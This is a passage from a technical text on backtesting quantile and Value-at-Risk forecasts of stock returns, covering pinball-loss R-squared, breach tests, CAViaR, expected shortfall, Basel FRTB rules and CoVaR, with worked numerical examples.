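The out-of-sample quantile $R^2$ has the same form as the one for the mean, with pinball loss in place of squared error:

$$R^2_\tau = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \rho_\tau(r_t - \hat q_t)}{\sum_t \rho_\tau(r_t - \bar q_t)}.$$

Here $\hat q_t$ is the model's forecast and $\bar q_t$ is the $\tau$-quantile of all returns before month $t$. A positive value means the model had the lower total loss. The table shows the calculation for four invented months at the 5% level.

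| Month | Return | Constant forecast | Loss | Model forecast | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −7% | 0.40 | −4% | 0.25 |
| 2 | −2% | −7% | 0.25 | −4% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 3% | −7% | 0.50 | −12% | 0.75 |
| 4 | −10% | −7% | 2.85 | −12% | 0.10 |

The losses add up to 4.00 for the constant forecast and 1.20 for the model, so the quantile $R^2$ is 70%. Without the fourth month, the totals are 1.15 and 1.10, and the $R^2$ is 4%. Real samples are longer, but a few crash months still strongly affect the $R^2$ for a tail quantile.

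A quantile $R^2$ is also smaller than a mean $R^2$ for the same amount of information. If returns are normal and a predictor explains 2% of their variance, it reduces the pinball loss at the median by only 1%, because pinball loss is proportional to the size of an error, not its square.

*Quantile Predictions for Equity Premium using Penalized Quantile Regression* (2025) applies the measure to monthly excess returns on the S&P 500. The model starts with 24 predictors and keeps or drops each one for all nine quantile levels at once. The table compares the model's $R^2$ on the full data from 1926 to 2021 with its $R^2$ on forecasts for 1965 to 2021, each made from earlier data. The mean forecast is the average of the nine quantile forecasts.

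| Target | On the data used for fitting | On new data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% quantile | 16.1% | 4.9% |
| 30% quantile | 6.7% | −0.5% |
| Median | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| 70% quantile | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| 90% quantile | 14.6% | 10.1% |
| Mean | 7.4% | −0.3% |

On new data, the gains are in the tails, with almost none at the median or the mean. A volatility forecast would produce the same pattern. Stock variance was one of the 24 predictors, and it had strong effects at low and high quantiles but dropped out of all three of the study's mean regressions. Since the benchmark was the past quantile, the study doesn't show how much of the 4.9% and 10.1% gains a GARCH model would also have achieved.

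### The Diebold-Mariano test

The Diebold-Mariano test checks whether a difference in average loss is larger than chance would produce. Let $d_t$ be the benchmark's loss minus the model's loss in period $t$. The test statistic is the average of $d_t$ divided by its standard error. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, a value above 1.64 is evidence that the model forecasts better than the benchmark. In the four-month example, the differences are 0.15, 0.15, −0.25 and 2.75. Their average is 0.70 and the standard error is 0.69, so the statistic is about 1.0, which is below 1.64 even though the $R^2$ is 70%.

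The test tends to be too conservative when one model is a special case of the other. For example, a constant quantile is a linear quantile model with a slope of zero. If the predictor is useless, both models have the same target, but error in the estimated slope raises the larger model's loss, as it does for mean forecasts. With 20 years of normally distributed monthly returns, the increase is about 0.9% at the 5% quantile. The statistic therefore tends to be negative when the predictor is useless, and the test misses many small but real improvements if it uses the usual critical values.

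For squared error, Clark and West proposed a correction in 2007, which *Stock return distribution and predictability* uses. It subtracts the average squared gap between the two forecasts from the larger model's average squared error. The correction depends on the algebra of squares, so it doesn't carry over to pinball loss. A rough substitute is the average of

$$(\tau - I_t)(\hat q_t - \bar q_t),$$

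where $I_t$ is 1 if the return fell below the constant forecast $\bar q_t$ and 0 otherwise. A positive average means that moving the constant forecast slightly towards the model's would have lowered its loss. Another option is to fit both models on a rolling window of fixed length and treat estimation noise as part of what the test compares.

Overlapping horizons make the ordinary standard error too small. Forecasts of 12-month returns made every month share 11 months of outcome with their neighbours, so their losses are correlated. If the loss differences were as correlated as the overlapping returns themselves, 600 monthly forecasts would contain only as much information as 50 independent ones, and the standard error would be too small by a factor of 3.5. The standard error should therefore include correlations up to 11 months apart. *Stock return distribution and predictability* avoids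 overlap by using one observation per calendar year, on the grounds that no correction is sure to work perfectly.

### Counting the breaches

A 5% quantile forecast should have breaches on 5% of days. Kupiec's test measures how far the actual count is from that. With $A$ breaches in $T$ days, the statistic is

$$2\left[A\ln\frac{A/T}{\tau} + (T-A)\ln\frac{1-A/T}{1-\tau}\right].$$

Suppose a forecaster expects 25 breaches in 500 days and gets 38. The breach rate is 7.6%, so the first term is 38 × ln(1.52) = 15.91 and the second is 462 × ln(0.9726) = −12.82. The test statistic is twice their sum, or 6.2. If the model were correct, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the test rejects this forecast, which understates the risk.

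With 500 days of data, a model passes at the 5% level if it has 17 to 35 breaches, or a breach rate of 3.4% to 7.0%. A model whose true rate is 6.5% would pass about seven times in ten. At the 1% level, any count from 2 to 9 passes. With more data, the test rejects much smaller deviations. In *Reliability-Aware ETF Tail-Risk Monitoring* (2026), a study of exchange-traded funds, a machine-learning model with a breach rate of 5.80% failed with a statistic of 5.76. The same rate over 500 days would mean 29 breaches and a statistic of 0.6, which passes. Regulators also count breaches, and the next section describes their rules.

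A worthless forecast can also have correct coverage. For example, a forecaster could pick 5% of days at random and forecast a 5% quantile of +50% on those days and −50% on all others. Returns always stay between these two values, so they breach the forecast only on the chosen days, and the breach rate is exactly 5%. If daily volatility is 1%, the average pinball loss is 4.75 percentage points, about 46 times that of the correct forecast.

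Nobody would issue that forecast, but a constant quantile forecast has a milder form of the same fault. Returns breach it too often in volatile months and too rarely in calm ones.

### Breaches that come in runs

If a forecast uses all the available information, a breach today shouldn't make one tomorrow more likely. Christoffersen's test compares the breach rate on days after a breach with the rate on all other days. Suppose 500 days include 25 breaches, and five of them came the day after another breach. The rate after a breach is 5/25 = 20%, and on other days it is 20/474 = 4.2%. Kupiec's statistic is zero because the overall breach rate is 5%, as expected. Christoffersen's independence statistic measures how much better two separate rates fit the sequence than one common rate. Here it is 7.6, above the same critical value of 3.84. Adding the two statistics gives a joint test of coverage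 and independence, with a critical value of 5.99.

*Bayesian Modeling for Uncertainty Management in Financial Risk Forecasting and Compliance* (2025) reports results for 1,257 days of S&P 500 returns between 2020 and 2024. The 5% forecasts from a model whose mean and variance drift slowly had 75 breaches, a rate of 6.0%. They passed Kupiec's test with a statistic of 2.3 but failed the independence test with a statistic of 4.1. The model's settings imply a memory of roughly 50 days, so it probably adapted too slowly to the crash of March 2020.

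Christoffersen's test considers only consecutive days, so it misses breaches that cluster in the same week without being adjacent. It also passes the absurd ±50% forecast, whose breaches fall on random days. Engle and Manganelli's dynamic quantile test is broader:

1. For each day compute the hit, $h_t = I_t - \tau$, which is 0.95 on a breach and −0.05 otherwise at the 5% level.
2. Regress $h_t$ on a constant, several earlier hits and the forecast itself. Any other variable known the day before, such as realized volatility, can join the list.
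3. Test whether all the coefficients are zero. With regressors $X$ and coefficients $b$, the statistic is $b'X'Xb/[\tau(1-\tau)]$, which has a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are regressors.

The absurd forecast fails because its value predicts every hit perfectly. For a more sensible forecast, a nonzero coefficient on realized volatility means the model responds too little or too much to volatility.

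### The choice of benchmark

In the market with calm and volatile months, a forecaster who knew which kind of month was coming reduced the pinball loss at the 5% quantile by 19% relative to the constant quantile, which is an $R^2$ of 19%. All of this gain comes from volatility, so the $R^2$ would be zero against a benchmark that also used the volatility. Many published gains in the tails, including those of Crump and colleagues, come from comparisons with a constant quantile. These gains show that volatility persists, which economists have known for decades.

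A better test uses a volatility-scaled past quantile, which risk managers call filtered historical simulation:

1. Fit a volatility model, usually GARCH, to past returns.
2. Divide each past return by the volatility that the model gave for that day.
3. Find the 5% quantile of the scaled returns.
4. Multiply it by the volatility forecast for tomorrow.

If the 5% quantile of the scaled returns is −1.7, a volatility forecast of 0.8% gives a quantile of −1.4%, and a forecast of 2.5% gives −4.3%. This benchmark lets the spread change but keeps the shape fixed. If a quantile regression beats it, the regression either captures changes in shape or forecasts volatility better. An analyst can tell which by giving both models the same volatility measure.

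When comparing forecasting models, it is easy to overlook whether they use the same data. In *Forecasting the Return Distribution Using High-Frequency Volatility Measures*, Hua and Manzan found that a quantile model beat an asymmetric GARCH on S&P 500 futures, particularly in the right tail. But the quantile model used volatility measured from returns within the day, while a standard GARCH uses daily returns, so part of its advantage may come from the data rather than from quantile regression.

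A GARCH benchmark also needs a realistic shock distribution, because one that assumes normal shocks can be easy to beat at the 1% level. In *Quantile-based modeling of scale dynamics in financial returns*, Liu and Luger (2026) simulated returns with skewed, fat-tailed shocks. At the 1% level, the average error of a GARCH model that assumed normal shocks was about five times that of one that allowed for skew and fat tails.

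### What the comparisons on stock indices found

Liu and Luger also ran the fullest recent comparison, with 28 models on eight stock indices from North America and Europe. They refitted each model every day on the latest 1,250 returns and made 4,106 forecasts over a period that includes the COVID-19 crash. The table gives the average rank of some of these models by pinball loss across the eight indices, where 1 is best.

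| Model | 1% quantile | 2.5% quantile | 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Luger's quantile-scale model | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Recursive quantile model, asymmetric | 10.6 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| EGARCH, normal shocks | 15.8 | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| GARCH, skewed fat-tailed shocks | 8.0 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| GARCH, normal shocks | 24.1 | 18.5 | 12.6 |

The recursive model makes today's quantile depend on yesterday's quantile and return. Both it and EGARCH, a GARCH variant, allow losses to raise risk more than gains do. Liu and Luger's own model, which ranked first at all three levels, also does this. It uses quantile regression to forecast the gap between an upper and a lower quantile, then multiplies that gap by a fixed quantile of the rescaled returns, so the shape of its distribution never changes. The model is therefore a volatility-scaled past quantile with a different measure of volatility, and its success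 doesn't suggest that each quantile needs its own predictors.

The ranking also does not clearly separate many of the models. Liu and Luger used a model confidence set, which repeatedly removes the worst model until the rest are statistically indistinguishable from the best. At the 5% level, 15 of the 28 models remained in the set for all eight indices, including the plain GARCH model with normal shocks.

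*Neural Score-Driven Volatility and Risk Forecasting* (2026) found a similar result for 2.5% quantiles on eight indices, including those of Japan, Hong Kong and Australia. It studies score-driven models, which update volatility each day in the direction that would have made the latest return more probable. A version with a neural network had the lowest pinball loss on five of the eight indices. But a simple score-driven model with fat-tailed shocks was in the confidence set for all eight, and the neural version for only seven.

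In the study of exchange-traded funds, an asymmetric GARCH with fat-tailed shocks had the lowest pinball loss at the 5% level, 0.001235 compared with 0.001255 for the machine-learning model. Its breach rate was 5.31%, with a Kupiec statistic of 0.89. But its coverage got worse during market stress and varied considerably between funds.

In the recent study *Bayesian Modeling for Uncertainty Management in Financial Risk Forecasting and Compliance*, a GARCH model with fat-tailed shocks had breaches on 10.3% of days, twice the intended rate, while a neural network had breaches on 5.4% and passed every test. A well-fitted GARCH rarely misses by that much on a major index, so the setup is a more likely cause than the method, and it is worth checking before concluding that the neural network is better.

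Goel, Pasricha and Kanniainen (2024), in *Time-Series Foundation AI Model for Value-at-Risk Forecasting*, tested TimesFM, a pretrained time-series model from Google, on an index of 100 large companies and 91 of its members over 2,268 days from 2015 to 2023. Without further training, the model forecast only the 10% quantile, and its forecasts were much worse than those of the best econometric models. After training on these stocks' returns, it matched the best econometric benchmark, a score-driven model, on pinball loss. Its breach counts were closer to the expected number at some levels. At the 1% level, they were closer than the score-driven model's by an average of about two breaches in 2,268 days. The plain quantile of the last 512 days' returns passed Kupiec's test on more series than the score-driven model did, which reflects a weakness of Kupiec's test more than the accuracy of the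 plain quantile.

Gross, Kruger and Toerien (2025), in *Standard and stressed value at risk forecasting using dynamic Bayesian networks*, found that autoregressive models gave the most accurate ten-day forecasts of the 1% quantile of S&P 500 returns. The new dynamic Bayesian networks did only about as well as the quantile of past returns.

Pinball loss makes it hard to tell good models apart, because it is nearly flat around its minimum. If returns are normal and a forecaster's volatility is 10% too high or too low, the pinball loss at the 5% quantile rises by only about 1.4%. *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (2026) shows the effect in real data. Its machine-learning models forecast volatility better than standard ones, but the differences in loss were smaller and less significant for the 5% quantiles built from those forecasts by filtered historical simulation.

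These are all daily or ten-day forecasts, and monthly comparisons with volatility models are scarcer and older. Zhao (2013), in *Forecasting the Stock Return Distribution Using Macro-Finance Variables*, combined quantile regressions on 11 economic and financial variables and compared them with volatility models on monthly S&P 500 returns from 1959 to 2011. A combination of realized-volatility models beat the combined quantile regressions by about 0.02 a month in log predictive score (p = 0.09). Combining all 30 models barely improved on realized volatility alone. But in the top 10% of the distribution, the quantile regressions were significantly better than the realized-volatility models. This fits Cenesizoglu and Timmermann's finding that economic variables help most in the upper tail, and it is the best evidence here that they add information beyond volatility.

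The same problem arises in forecasting economic growth. Brownlees and Souza (2021) compared quantile regressions with GARCH models for GDP growth in 24 countries in *Backtesting global Growth-at-Risk*. They found similar accuracy, with GARCH slightly more accurate if anything.

### Common failures and how they show

Look-ahead is the use of information that nobody had at the time. Besides getting publication dates wrong, an analyst can introduce it by standardizing a predictor with its whole-sample average or by choosing a penalty using the whole sample. One symptom is a high $R^2$ at the median, where forecasts without look-ahead get close to zero. A useful check is to delay every predictor by one more month. Forecasts based on slow-moving variables such as valuation ratios should lose little accuracy, so a sharp fall suggests a timing error. Forecasts based on volatility will lose some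 accuracy anyway, because changes in volatility fade over time.

When analysts choose predictors after seeing the results, the model fits the original data better than it forecasts new data. In the penalized-regression study, an ordinary mean regression with predictors chosen step by step had an $R^2$ of 10.8% in-sample and −12.8% out of sample. The gap is uninformative if the analyst also tried many versions on the "new" data and reported the best. *Forking paths in financial economics* (2024) uses equity-premium prediction as its first illustration of how much such choices can matter. *Stock return distribution and predictability* notes that forecasts of the mean look even weaker when researchers use only predictors an investor would have known about at the time. The remedy for selective reporting is to report the results for every reasonable window, start date and set of predictors.

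The choice of test period also affects the results. The penalized-regression study reports results for 1965–1972, 1976–2007 and 2010–2019, which leave out the oil shock, the 2008 crisis and COVID-19. The $R^2$ for the mean was above 3% in the first two periods, but −0.3% for the full period from 1965 to 2021. The full-period figure is the relevant one because an investor in 1972 could not have known to avoid the next three years.

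A result is fragile if the sample contains too few crises. The simplest check is to plot the running total of the loss difference $d_t$. A steady rise means that the model's advantage built up gradually, while one or two large jumps mean that the result depends on one or two events, like the fourth month in the example. Forecasters should also compute breach rates separately for volatile periods, since the overall rate can hide deterioration under stress like that of the GARCH model for exchange-traded funds.

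The relation between predictors and returns may change, in which case the running total rises for some years and then flattens or falls. In Zhao's comparison, combining all the models was significantly better than using realized volatility alone on data ending in December 2008, but the advantage disappeared when three more years of data were added. *Persistence-Robust Break Detection in Predictive CoVaR Regressions* (2024) develops a test for changes in quantile slopes that remains valid for very persistent predictors, and applies it to the US equity premium, where most of the standard predictors have a persistence between 0.959 and 0.994. A break is a reason to try a shorter fitting window, even though a shorter window contains fewer tail returns.

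## Using quantile forecasts to measure and limit risk

Value-at-Risk (VaR) is a forecast lower quantile of the return with its sign reversed. If the 5% quantile of next month's return is −12.6%, the 5% VaR is a loss of 12.6% of the holding's value. Banks often label VaR by the probability that the loss stays within it, so a "95% VaR" corresponds to the 5% quantile and a "99% VaR" to the 1% quantile. Financial firms developed VaR in the early 1990s to give senior managers a single figure for a portfolio's risk. From 1996, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, used VaR to decide how much capital banks must hold against trading losses.

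Suppose a fund has $10 million in the market described in earlier sections, where monthly returns are normal with a mean of 0.6% and a standard deviation of 3% in calm months and 8% in volatile ones. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss when losses exceed the VaR. For normal returns with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the 5% VaR is $1.645\sigma - m$ and the ES is $2.063\sigma - m$.

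| | Calm month | Volatile month |
|---|---|---|
| 5% quantile of the return | −4.3% | −12.6% |
| VaR | $0.43 million | $1.26 million |
| Expected shortfall | $0.56 million | $1.59 million |

The fund would therefore expect to lose more than $1.26 million in one out of every 20 volatile months, and an average of about $1.59 million in those months.

### What Value-at-Risk leaves out

VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond it. In the earlier example of ten equally likely returns, the two worst were −12% and −6%, so the 20% VaR is 6% and the ES is 9%, the average of the two losses. If the worst return becomes −30%, the VaR is still 6% but the ES doubles to 18%. A trader with a VaR limit could exploit this by selling insurance against rare crashes, which earns a small steady income and puts the large losses beyond the quantile.

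VaR can also penalise diversification. Suppose each of two independent loans has a 4% chance of losing everything and otherwise loses nothing. The 5% VaR of either loan alone is zero. But an investor who puts half the money in each has a 7.84% chance that at least one fails, so the VaR rises to 50%. ES correctly falls, from 80% for a single loan to about 52% for the pair. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017), a thesis comparing several risk measures, concludes that ES and its close relatives have the most satisfying properties.

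### CAViaR: a quantile that follows its own past

The simplest estimate of daily VaR is the 5% quantile of the past year's returns. Engle and Manganelli (2004) point out in *CAViaR* that this estimate can drop sharply one year after a very bad day, when that day leaves the window, even if the market hasn't changed. A volatility model avoids this problem but assumes that extreme losses follow the same process as ordinary returns.

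Their alternative, conditional autoregressive Value-at-Risk (CAViaR), models the quantile directly. Volatile days come in runs, so tomorrow's VaR should be close to today's, with an adjustment for today's return. Let $V_t$ be the VaR for day $t$ as a positive percentage and $r_t$ the return on that day. The symmetric equation is

$$V_{t+1} = \beta_1 + \beta_2 V_t + \beta_3 |r_t|,$$

and the asymmetric one gives gains and losses separate coefficients:

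$$V_{t+1} = \beta_1 + \beta_2 V_t + \beta_3 \max(r_t, 0) + \beta_4 \max(-r_t, 0).$$

The term $\beta_2 V_t$ carries the influence of all earlier returns. In 1996, Koenker and Zhao regressed quantiles on the absolute size of past returns, but *Conditional Quantile Estimation for GARCH Models* explains that models of that type need many past returns to capture the long memory of volatility.

For the 5% VaR of the S&P 500, Engle and Manganelli estimated 0.0511, 0.9369 and 0.1341 for the symmetric equation and 0.0378, 0.9025, 0.0377 and 0.2871 for the asymmetric one. Suppose the VaR for day 1 is 1.5% and the market then falls 3%. The asymmetric equation gives a VaR for day 2 of

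0.0378 + 0.9025 × 1.5 + 0.2871 × 3 = 2.25%.

The table continues for two more days.

| Day | Return | Symmetric VaR for the next day | Asymmetric VaR for the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.0% | 1.86% | 2.25% |
| 2 | +2.0% | 2.06% | 2.15% |
| 3 | −0.5% | 2.05% | 2.12% |

On a $10 million holding, the asymmetric VaR rises from $150,000 to $225,000 after the first day. After the gain on day 2, it falls, while the symmetric VaR rises. The effect of a shock on the asymmetric VaR halves in about seven trading days.

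Engle and Manganelli also tried two other equations. In the "indirect GARCH" equation, $V_{t+1}^2$ depends on $V_t^2$ and $r_t^2$. The adaptive equation raises the VaR after a breach, by the same amount whatever the size of the breach, and lowers it slightly after every other day. In their estimate for the S&P 500 at the 5% level, a breach adds about 0.35 points and a day without one subtracts about 0.02, so 19 days without a breach cancel one breach.

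All four equations minimise pinball loss, but the linear programme from the section on fitting no longer works, because each day's VaR depends on the coefficients through every earlier day's VaR. The coefficients have to be found by a numerical search, which can get stuck at a poor solution. To reduce that risk for the asymmetric equation, Engle and Manganelli drew 100,000 random sets of coefficients, kept the 15 with the lowest loss, refined each one and chose the best.

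### How well CAViaR forecast

They fitted the equations to 2,892 daily returns on each of General Motors, IBM and the S&P 500, starting in April 1986, and tested them on the next 500 days, which ended in April 1999. The table shows how often returns breached the 5% VaR in the test period, with the p-value of the dynamic quantile test from the previous section in brackets. A small p-value means something known the day before could have helped predict the breaches.

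| Equation | General Motors | IBM | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 4.8% (0.99) | 6.0% (0.09) | 5.6% (0.0005) |
| Asymmetric | 5.0% (0.92) | 7.4% (0.007) | 6.4% (0.0007) |
| Indirect GARCH | 4.6% (0.88) | 7.4% (0.12) | 5.8% (0.0001) |
| Adaptive | 6.0% (0.37) | 5.0% (0.50) | 4.6% (0.02) |

The asymmetric equation had 32 breaches for the S&P 500, a number that would pass Kupiec's test, but the dynamic quantile test firmly rejects the equation. Engle and Manganelli attribute the rejection to a burst of volatility late in the sample. For IBM, the asymmetric equation had the lowest loss on the data used for fitting but too many breaches afterwards, a sign of overfitting.

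At the 1% level the ranking reversed. The adaptive equation failed the test for all three assets, although its breach rates of 1.2% to 1.8% looked acceptable, while the other three equations passed at the 1% significance level. Engle and Manganelli conclude that the tails may follow a different process from the rest of the returns, which would be evidence against GARCH. Their support for this is weak, since 500 days contain only about five breaches of a correct 1% VaR. They have stronger evidence that losses move the VaR more than gains, because the coefficient on losses was strongly significant for every asset at both levels and the one on gains sometimes was not.

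Later comparisons favour the method, though not in every case. Fabozzi, Focardi and colleagues write in *Index-Exciting CAViaR* that it does better in many cases than models that derive the quantile from an assumed return distribution. In Liu and Luger's comparison from the previous section, an asymmetric version of the method did well at the 2.5% level but poorly at the 1% level.

Massacci (2017) objects in *Tail Risk Dynamics in Stock Returns* that CAViaR requires the analyst to decide in advance how yesterday's return enters the equation. Massacci instead models only the returns beyond a fixed threshold, using an extreme-value distribution whose tail thickness changes daily in the direction that makes the latest observation more probable. For US portfolios sorted by company size, the model's estimates of tail risk rise in recessions, and by more for large companies than for small ones.

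### Neural networks for Value-at-Risk

A neural network can replace the fixed CAViaR equation with a flexible function of past returns. The 2025 and 2026 studies in the previous section suggest that the gain over a good econometric model is small. A convincing test would compare the network with a fat-tailed asymmetric GARCH model, CAViaR and a volatility-scaled past quantile, using the same data for all of them.

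Networks often fit the past too closely, which makes their VaR too low. Besher and colleagues include a repair for this in their survey, called conformalized quantile regression. Applied to a lower quantile, it works as follows:

1. Fit the network on older data.
2. For each of the latest 500 days, which the network has not seen, subtract the forecast quantile from the actual return.
3. Find the 5% quantile of these differences.
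4. Add it to every new quantile forecast.

Suppose returns fell below the forecast on 45 of the 500 days, and by more than 0.3 points on 25 of them. Step 3 gives −0.3, so every new VaR rises by 0.3 points. The method assumes that the 500 days resemble future days, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the return distribution. It also adds the same 0.3 points in calm and volatile markets, so breaches can still cluster even after the average breach rate is corrected.

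### Why expected shortfall has no loss of its own

A forecaster can estimate VaR by minimising pinball loss, but no loss function can be used this way to estimate ES alone. Suppose portfolio A always returns −10%, while portfolio B returns −20% with probability 5% and zero otherwise. At the 10% level, the average return in the worst cases is −10% for both. If a suitable loss function existed, a forecast of −10% would minimise the expected loss for each portfolio, and so also for an investment that has an equal chance of being A or B. But the average return in the worst 10% of cases for that investment is −12.5%.

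If some loss function made ES the best forecast, a forecast of −10% would have the lowest average penalty under both A and B. If a coin toss then decided which portfolio an investor gets, the average penalty of any forecast would be halfway between its penalties under A and B, so −10% would still be the best forecast. But the worst 10% of cases would now consist of −20% with probability 2.5% and −10% with probability 7.5%, which gives an ES of −12.5%. Therefore no loss function can make ES the best forecast for A, B and the coin toss.

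The two portfolios have different 10% quantiles, −10% for A and zero for B, and this difference causes the contradiction. If two distributions share both their VaR and their ES, a coin toss between them leaves both numbers unchanged. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that VaR and ES together do have a loss function, under mild conditions. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, set out a whole family of them. One convenient member is

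$$L(v,e,r) = \ln(-e) + \frac{v}{e} - 1 + \frac{\max(v-r,\,0)}{\tau\,(-e)},$$

where $v$ is the forecast $\tau$-quantile and $e$ the forecast average return below it, both negative. With $\tau = 0.05$, $v = -12.6$ and $e = -15.9$, a return of −5% costs 2.56 and a return of −20% costs 11.9. If $v$ is correct and the true average tail return is $e^*$, the average loss simplifies to $\ln(-e) + e^*/e - 1$, which is smallest at $e = e^*$.

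Two forecasters can be compared this way only if both report VaR and ES. Expectiles have their own loss, which weights squared errors unequally just as pinball loss weights absolute errors, and they can also reward diversification. But an expectile is harder to explain to a board of directors than an average loss.

### Three ways to forecast it

Taylor (2019), in *Forecasting Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall Using a Semiparametric Approach…*, starts from a link between ES and pinball loss. The lowest average pinball loss equals $\tau$ times the gap between the mean return and the average return in the tail. In the ten-return example at $\tau = 0.1$, the mean is −0.3 and the worst return is −12, so the loss is 0.1 × 11.7 = 1.17, as in the first section. Daily returns average almost zero, so ES is close to this loss divided by $\tau$.

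Taylor estimates value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES) together by maximising the likelihood of an asymmetric Laplace distribution, whose log density falls in proportion to pinball loss. The distribution's location is the VaR, which follows a CAViaR equation, and its scale gives the ES. In one version, ES is a fixed multiple of VaR. In another, the gap between them changes only after a return breaches the VaR.

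Patton, Ziegel and Chen (2019), in *Dynamic Semiparametric Models for Expected Shortfall (and Value-at-Risk)*, minimise the joint loss above. Each day their main models move the forecasts in the direction that would have lowered the loss on the latest return. On daily returns for four international stock indices, the new models beat GARCH and rolling-window forecasts. One version moves VaR and ES in proportion through a single factor, so it resembles a volatility model that learns only from tail returns.

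The simplest way to estimate ES is to average several tail quantiles, since ES is the average of the VaRs at all levels below $\tau$. For the $10 million holding in a volatile month, averaging the quantiles at 1.25%, 2.5%, 3.75% and 5% gives an ES of $1.47 million, compared with a true ES of $1.59 million. The estimate is too low because each level is at the mild end of its quarter of the tail. Averaging the quantiles at the midpoints of the quarters, 0.625%, 1.875%, 3.125% and 4.375%, gives $1.57 million. With a fat-tailed t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, the midpoints give an ES about 5% too low before any estimation error, and a quantile regression has few returns to work with at 0.625%.

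If the tail follows the power law from the section on fitting, ES equals VaR divided by $1-\xi$, so there is no need to forecast quantiles at the extreme levels. With a 5% VaR of 7.4% and $\xi = 0.3$, ES is 10.6%.

### The Basel rules

The Basel Committee's revised market-risk standard, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), replaces VaR with ES for setting capital. Banks that use internal models calculate ES at the 97.5% level, which is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, and calibrate it to a period of severe market stress. The basic horizon is 10 days and is longer for assets that take longer to sell.

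Switching from 99% VaR to 97.5% ES makes almost no difference for normal returns, where the two measures are 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. With the fat-tailed t-distribution, they are 2.65 and 2.82, so ES is about 7% higher.

The standard still tests models by counting VaR breaches. A bank compares its one-day 99% VaR with the profits and losses of the past 250 trading days. A correct model would have 2.5 breaches on average. A bank with up to four breaches is in the green zone and has a capital multiplier of 1.5. The multiplier rises through the yellow zone of five to nine breaches and reaches 2 in the red zone, which starts at ten. A trading desk must stop using its model if it has more than 12 breaches at the 99% level or 30 at the 97.5% level.

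The count of VaR exceedances does not reliably distinguish accurate models from inaccurate ones. A correct model falls in the yellow zone in about 11% of years. When losses exceed a model's VaR twice as often as they should, the model still falls in the green zone in about 44% of years.

Fissler and colleagues explain that regulators can backtest ES even though it has no loss function of its own, and that critics who argued otherwise confused two tasks. Checking whether one model's ES is correct needs no loss function, and several such tests exist. Ranking two models does need one, and the joint loss provides it.

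One proposed backtest ranks models by applying the Diebold-Mariano test to the joint losses of the bank's model and a standard model. The bank's model is rated green if it is significantly better than the standard model, red if it is significantly worse and yellow otherwise. If regulators required a green result, the burden of proof would move to the bank, much as a drug company has to show that its medicine works.

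A simulation in which the mean return changed every day showed the benefit. One forecaster knew the day's mean, and the other knew only the overall distribution. When the bank had the informed model, each of the four tests gave a green result in 87% to 94% of 250-day samples. When the bank had the uninformed model, the traditional tests tended to accept it, even though the regulator's standard model was much better, because the uninformed VaR has the right number of breaches. The simulated mean was also independent from day to day, so the breaches did not cluster.

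The simulation makes models easier to rank than they are in practice, because the daily mean explained half of the variance of returns. Real risk models differ far less, so a comparison over 250 days would often end in the yellow zone.

### Where adoption stands in late 2026

In the European Union, the new market-risk rules apply from 1 January 2027, but temporary changes offset most of their effect on capital requirements. The EU put the rest of Basel III, the wider package of bank standards, into force by January 2025. It postponed the market-risk part twice, which used up its legal power to delay. On 4 June 2026, the Commission adopted the temporary changes, which last three years and include a multiplier that offsets increases in capital requirements, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*. The European Parliament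 and the Council had up to six months to object. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) describes this as a three-year delay, but the banking lobby AFME (2026) describes it as implementation with an offset, which is closer to the Commission's text.

The Commission also intended to start work on permanent changes to FRTB in the second half of 2026, to keep EU banks on equal terms with US ones (Wilkes, 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*). In October, Bautzer (2026) found that the temporary relief had done little to encourage European banks to use internal models (*Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*). This matters for quantile forecasting because only the internal-model route uses a bank's own ES forecast. By December, dealers were asking for a new parameter to recognise diversification across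 asset classes (Wilkes, 2026, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*).

The UK will apply its version of the package from 1 January 2027, except for the new internal-model rules, which start on 1 January 2028 (Regulation Tomorrow, *Implementation of Basel 3.1*, 2026). During that year, banks keep their existing model permissions. In June 2026 the regulator opened a consultation on the internal-model rules, which the Bank of England called the final piece of the UK's implementation.

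The United States has not set a start date. In March 2026, three federal agencies withdrew a controversial 2023 proposal and issued new ones, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the Fed expected to finalise the rules shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). For now, large US trading banks use the older rules, which are based on 99% VaR.

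### CoVaR: one institution and the whole system

A bank's VaR doesn't measure how much its troubles coincide with trouble elsewhere. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016) use quantile regression to measure this in *CoVaR*. CoVaR is the VaR of the whole financial system when one institution's return is at a given level. ΔCoVaR is the difference between the system's VaR when the institution's return is at its own VaR and when it is at its median.

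1. Regress a low quantile of the system's return on the institution's return.
2. Estimate the institution's own low quantile and its median.
3. Multiply the slope from step 1 by the distance between the two numbers in step 2.

Suppose the 5% quantile of the system's weekly return, in percent, is $-3.0 + 0.4x$, where $x$ is the bank's return in the same week. The bank's median return is 0.2% and its 5% quantile is −8%. The system's VaR is 2.9% when the bank's return is at its median and 6.2% when it is at its 5% quantile. ΔCoVaR is the difference, 0.4 × 8.2, or 3.3 percentage points. To let the measure change over time, Adrian and Brunnermeier add variables from the previous week, such as credit spreads and market volatility, to the regressions.

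They found that size, leverage, reliance on short-term funding and asset-price booms all help forecast a high ΔCoVaR. A forward-looking version, calculated with data up to the end of 2006, would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR in the 2007–2009 crisis.

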